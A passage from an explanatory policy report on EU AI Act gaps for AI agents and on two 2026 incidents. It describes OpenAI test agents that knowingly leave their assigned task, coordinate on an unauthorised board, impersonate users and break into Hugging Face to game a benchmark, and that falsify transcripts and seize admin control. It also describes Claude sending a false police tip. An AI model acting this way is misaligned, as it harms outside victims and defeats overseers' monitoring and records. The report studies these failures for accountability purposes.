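Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, but many agents have no single purpose. Suppose the instructions for Dana's office assistant forbid using it for recruitment, but once the rules apply, she asks it to rank 30 applicants for a junior post.

Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the provider's duties. Dana's firm would then be responsible for risk management, testing and logging, probably without realizing it. The law therefore does assign responsibility to someone, and the critics are wrong if they mean otherwise. But the firm would have trouble carrying out these duties, since it did not design the assistant and may not be able to add the logging that Article 12 requires. The original provider has to cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out turning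 its system into a high-risk one.

Nannini and colleagues see two sensible choices for companies that sell general-purpose agents. A company can exclude high-risk uses by contract and by technical means, or design the agent for the strictest rules it can foresee. High-risk uses are hard to block by technical means, because an assistant that can read documents and write summaries can also rank applicants, and a filter that blocks the word "applicant" won't reliably stop it.

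An agent's behaviour can also change without a new instruction, for example as it builds up a memory of earlier tasks. The Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification" that the original assessment did not plan for. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers of high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how those agents change. Article 12 supports this conclusion, since one purpose of the logs is to detect such changes.

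### Identifying an agent to another machine

Article 50 requires disclosure to people, but when Dana's AI travel agent opens an airline's website, it interacts with a server. For the same reason, Article 50 would not have required Perplexity's Assistant to identify itself to Amazon's computers.

Other parts of the Act come close to requiring agents to be identified, but do not require it. The marks the Act requires in AI-generated text could help a hotel's software recognise that AI wrote an email, but they need not show which agent sent it or for whom. A click on a "pay" button carries no such mark. The Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but it registers products rather than the individual agents running at a given moment. Chan and colleagues compare this to listing an aircraft's type without its tail number.

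The code of practice mentions ways to identify models among the measures that could make groups of agents safer. This is the closest the EU's AI rules come to agent IDs, but the code is voluntary, and identifying a model does not identify a particular agent because the same model can power millions of them.

Legislators may have good reasons to leave this gap open. An identifier that follows Dana's agent from site to site could count as her personal data, so an EU duty to identify agents would also have to comply with the GDPR. Websites could also use the identification to exclude competitors.

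### No required record of delegated authority

Even a complete log under Article 12 might not show who gave an agent its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that reconstructing the chain of authorization becomes a legal obligation for high-risk systems. That goes further than the text of the Act, which requires the system's "functioning" to be traceable. A log could show every step of a rejection without showing that Dana had given the agent permission to send it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would put that permission in a separate delegation record, which the Act doesn't mention.

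A better argument for the duty starts from Article 15's cybersecurity requirement that high-risk systems resist attempts by outsiders to misuse them. Nannini and colleagues reason that a provider can meet this requirement only with permissions enforced outside the model, authorization of each tool call, and logs that distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. Such logs would contain much of what an investigator needs. But their conclusion is about good engineering, and a regulator or court might accept less.

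The law firm Steptoe responds to such criticism by pointing out that agents are already subject to extensive EU regulation, including data protection and cybersecurity law (*AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*). But those laws close only part of the gap.

The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully. A company that processes data for another must follow that company's documented instructions, which can serve as evidence of delegated authority. Dana could ask her travel agent's provider for the personal data it holds about her, including old conversations. But the GDPR does not require a record of each action, and it requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so a provider that erased her request to the agent after 30 days might be complying.

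The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may do more, because from December 2027 it will require products to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and let users opt out of this recording. The law could cover a travel agent that Dana installs as an app, but may not cover one she reaches only through a website. The required records are for security, so they need not include her €900 limit.

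The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, which gives companies a reason to keep records. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. If Dana's agent pays €840 for a ticket despite her €200 limit, she would have to rely on contract, consumer or payment law.

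Under the July amendments, the Commission's AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, as would be the case if Dana's travel agent came from OpenAI or Google. The office can order such a company to keep data and documents that it needs to check compliance, a new power that could matter for agents outside the high-risk group. So far the office has mostly relied on discussions with companies, and it plans to use formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. An order could preserve a travel agent's existing logs during an investigation, but it could not supply records of bookings that the company had never logged.

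## What identity and records showed in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an agent that Anthropic was running sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Both companies had detailed logs of what their agents had done. Hugging Face nevertheless published its first account of the attack without knowing who was behind it, and the police did not hear from Anthropic for more than eleven weeks.

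The same questions apply to each case. Could the outside party identify the agent? Had anyone defined and enforced the agent's authority? Who held the records, and who read them?

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access.

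After the attack, OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

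The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them could not solve. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To get a better score, the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

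### Who the intruders were

The agents impersonated real Hugging Face users by logging in with credentials that those users had accidentally exposed online. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. A day later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its intruder took them. Hugging Face's records also contained the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

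The two companies therefore identified the agents by comparing records, not from anything the agents had presented. Hugging Face already had one clue, the server's name, but an attacker could have planted it, and only OpenAI could confirm what it meant.

Identification was also weak inside OpenAI. Many agents had shared one credential for the internal service from which they installed software, and where they later built the message board. After an earlier compromise of that service, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on July 5 and 6, but the attack on Hugging Face still followed. Removing the shared credential did not by itself give each agent its own, which might have made messages easier to trace. Still, the attack is a reason not to expect better credentials to stop agents that can discover new software flaws.

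### Instructions and unofficial assignments

OpenAI had told each agent to attack one target through one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined the attack on it anyway. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon took part.

The agents also gave one another work. One agent, which no person had put in charge, sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. An agent could assign work on the message board just by asking, whereas under a delegation protocol such as RFC 8693 it would have needed a token to give another agent any authority.

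OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried this behavior over to unofficial channels. Signed assignments might have helped an agent reject a stranger's request, but only if the model, or the program around it, required a signature. OpenAI plans to train its agents to resist messages from unverified channels.

### What investigators could reconstruct

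Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, according to its technical timeline, which is quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Part of the evidence came from Hugging Face's own platform logs, and the rest came from logs the agents had left on a third party's computer that they used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved the second set while stopping the attack, so its reconstruction depended partly on luck.

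Wijk and colleagues had much more evidence. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

Different records led investigators to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, since many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In its August report, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The agents' reasoning is probably better evidence of motive than their actions, because an agent might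 open the same file for either purpose.

However, the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

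OpenAI also did not copy the message board until July 20, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but again could not rule it out. The kind of independent log that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would have removed some of this doubt, provided the agents could not reach it.

An audit trail can also be too long for people to check, even when it is nearly complete. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and its analysis tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear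 that an agent had acted deceptively.

### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI had warnings two weeks before the breach. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

After another alert on July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

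OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

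The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight. An alert reached staff in June and they let the test continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the additional alerts.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes much less serious behaviour. Anthropic grouped the cases into four kinds:

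- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that a website had restricted to people with a token or a paid account;
- getting around limits on Claude's tool for opening web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

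On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip through a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was from that website (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes Claude as posing as a person.

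The police could probably see only what Claude had typed and the internet address it came from. If Anthropic's software had signed the request and the police website had checked the signature, the police could have traced it to Anthropic. But a tip line has good reason not to demand identification from everyone, since witnesses may fear retaliation. The police could require identification only from agents, but an agent that ignored the rule would look like an anonymous witness.

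Anthropic had let Claude choose its own task, which left its authority very loosely defined, so it is unclear whether Claude broke an instruction by sending the form. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. A tool that could fill in forms but not send them would probably have prevented both incidents.

### Why the police heard so late

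Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

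In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, and their omission from the scan may explain why that case took so long to find.

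Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found no other cases as serious as those four. The July scan would not have covered an exercise on ordinary web pages, and the larger search was for intrusions. Judging by the scope and dates of the searches, the most likely explanation is that the record of the tip existed all along but nobody had searched for that kind of mistake.

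After these cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. It also thought clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so a company cannot rely on clear instructions.

### What better controls might have changed

The published accounts establish what the agents did. They cannot establish what would have happened under different controls, so these entries are judgements:

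| Control | Hugging Face break-in | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Faster tracing inside OpenAI, but probably no prevention | Little effect, since Anthropic could find the agent in its transcripts |
| Signed requests to outside services | Little effect, because the agents posed as real users | Police could have contacted Anthropic at once, if their website checked signatures |
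| Permissions enforced outside the model | Some protection, but the agents could find unknown flaws in the controls | Probable prevention |
| Staff who search the logs and act on alerts | Possible prevention from June 27 onwards | Earlier notice to the police |
| A copy of the logs that agents cannot reach | More reliable evidence | Little effect, since nobody disputes what Claude sent |

Simple limits would have worked best against the simple mistake, but the company needed people willing to stop the test to deal with hundreds of agents skilled at hacking.

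### When a test causes the harm

Both incidents happened while a company was testing or exercising a model. To measure its models' hacking ability, OpenAI had to give them hard tasks, plenty of time and fewer safeguards, so these agents needed especially strict permissions and close supervision. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities without addressing how companies contain the tested agents could make such accidents more likely.

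The records also helped OpenAI find problems in the models themselves that no access token could have revealed. When it reviewed past transcripts, it found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems outside their task, and that this behaviour had become more common during one training run.

OpenAI then built a new test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That result is encouraging for customers, although models that recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

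### Access to the developer's records

Other victims might never have discovered the agents without the developer's help. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. In two of those accounts, the models only read data. Because the models had used valid credentials, the owners might have seen nothing unusual.

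A developer that discloses an incident can still control much of what the public learns. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and agreed on seven questions with them. The scope excluded the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

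On the forum LessWrong, several readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms, and one denied that the investigation was independent in any sense. That claim goes too far, because the investigators took no payment, published damaging findings, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they marked. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

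The limits on scope are a more serious problem than the deletions, because readers cannot judge what nobody was allowed to examine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. One LessWrong reader proposed legally required access, like that of US transport accident investigators. A legal duty would have a clear advantage, since companies have less reason to volunteer records that embarrass them.

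### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta argues that this made the company a public nuisance and that its safety promises deceived people. Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

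Bonta and OpenAI disagree about whether the company should have seen the attack coming. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), while OpenAI's August report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The alerts of June 27 and July 5 could become important evidence, since they show that staff knew of some of the behaviour before the attack.

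OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out, and pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The company said it would keep working with Bonta's office. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and Bonta's allegations were still untested.

Bonta does not need to show which of the 700 agents did what. OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set their task, so there is little of the usual dispute over whether the provider, deployer or user is responsible. Criminal law fits less well, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Act, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment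 that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The suit could bring out records that METR's investigators never saw, because a court can order a company to hand over evidence. It could also make other developers more cautious about publishing their own records. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had interfered with its monitoring, and an OpenAI research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less to cite if OpenAI had searched its logs less thoroughly or published less.
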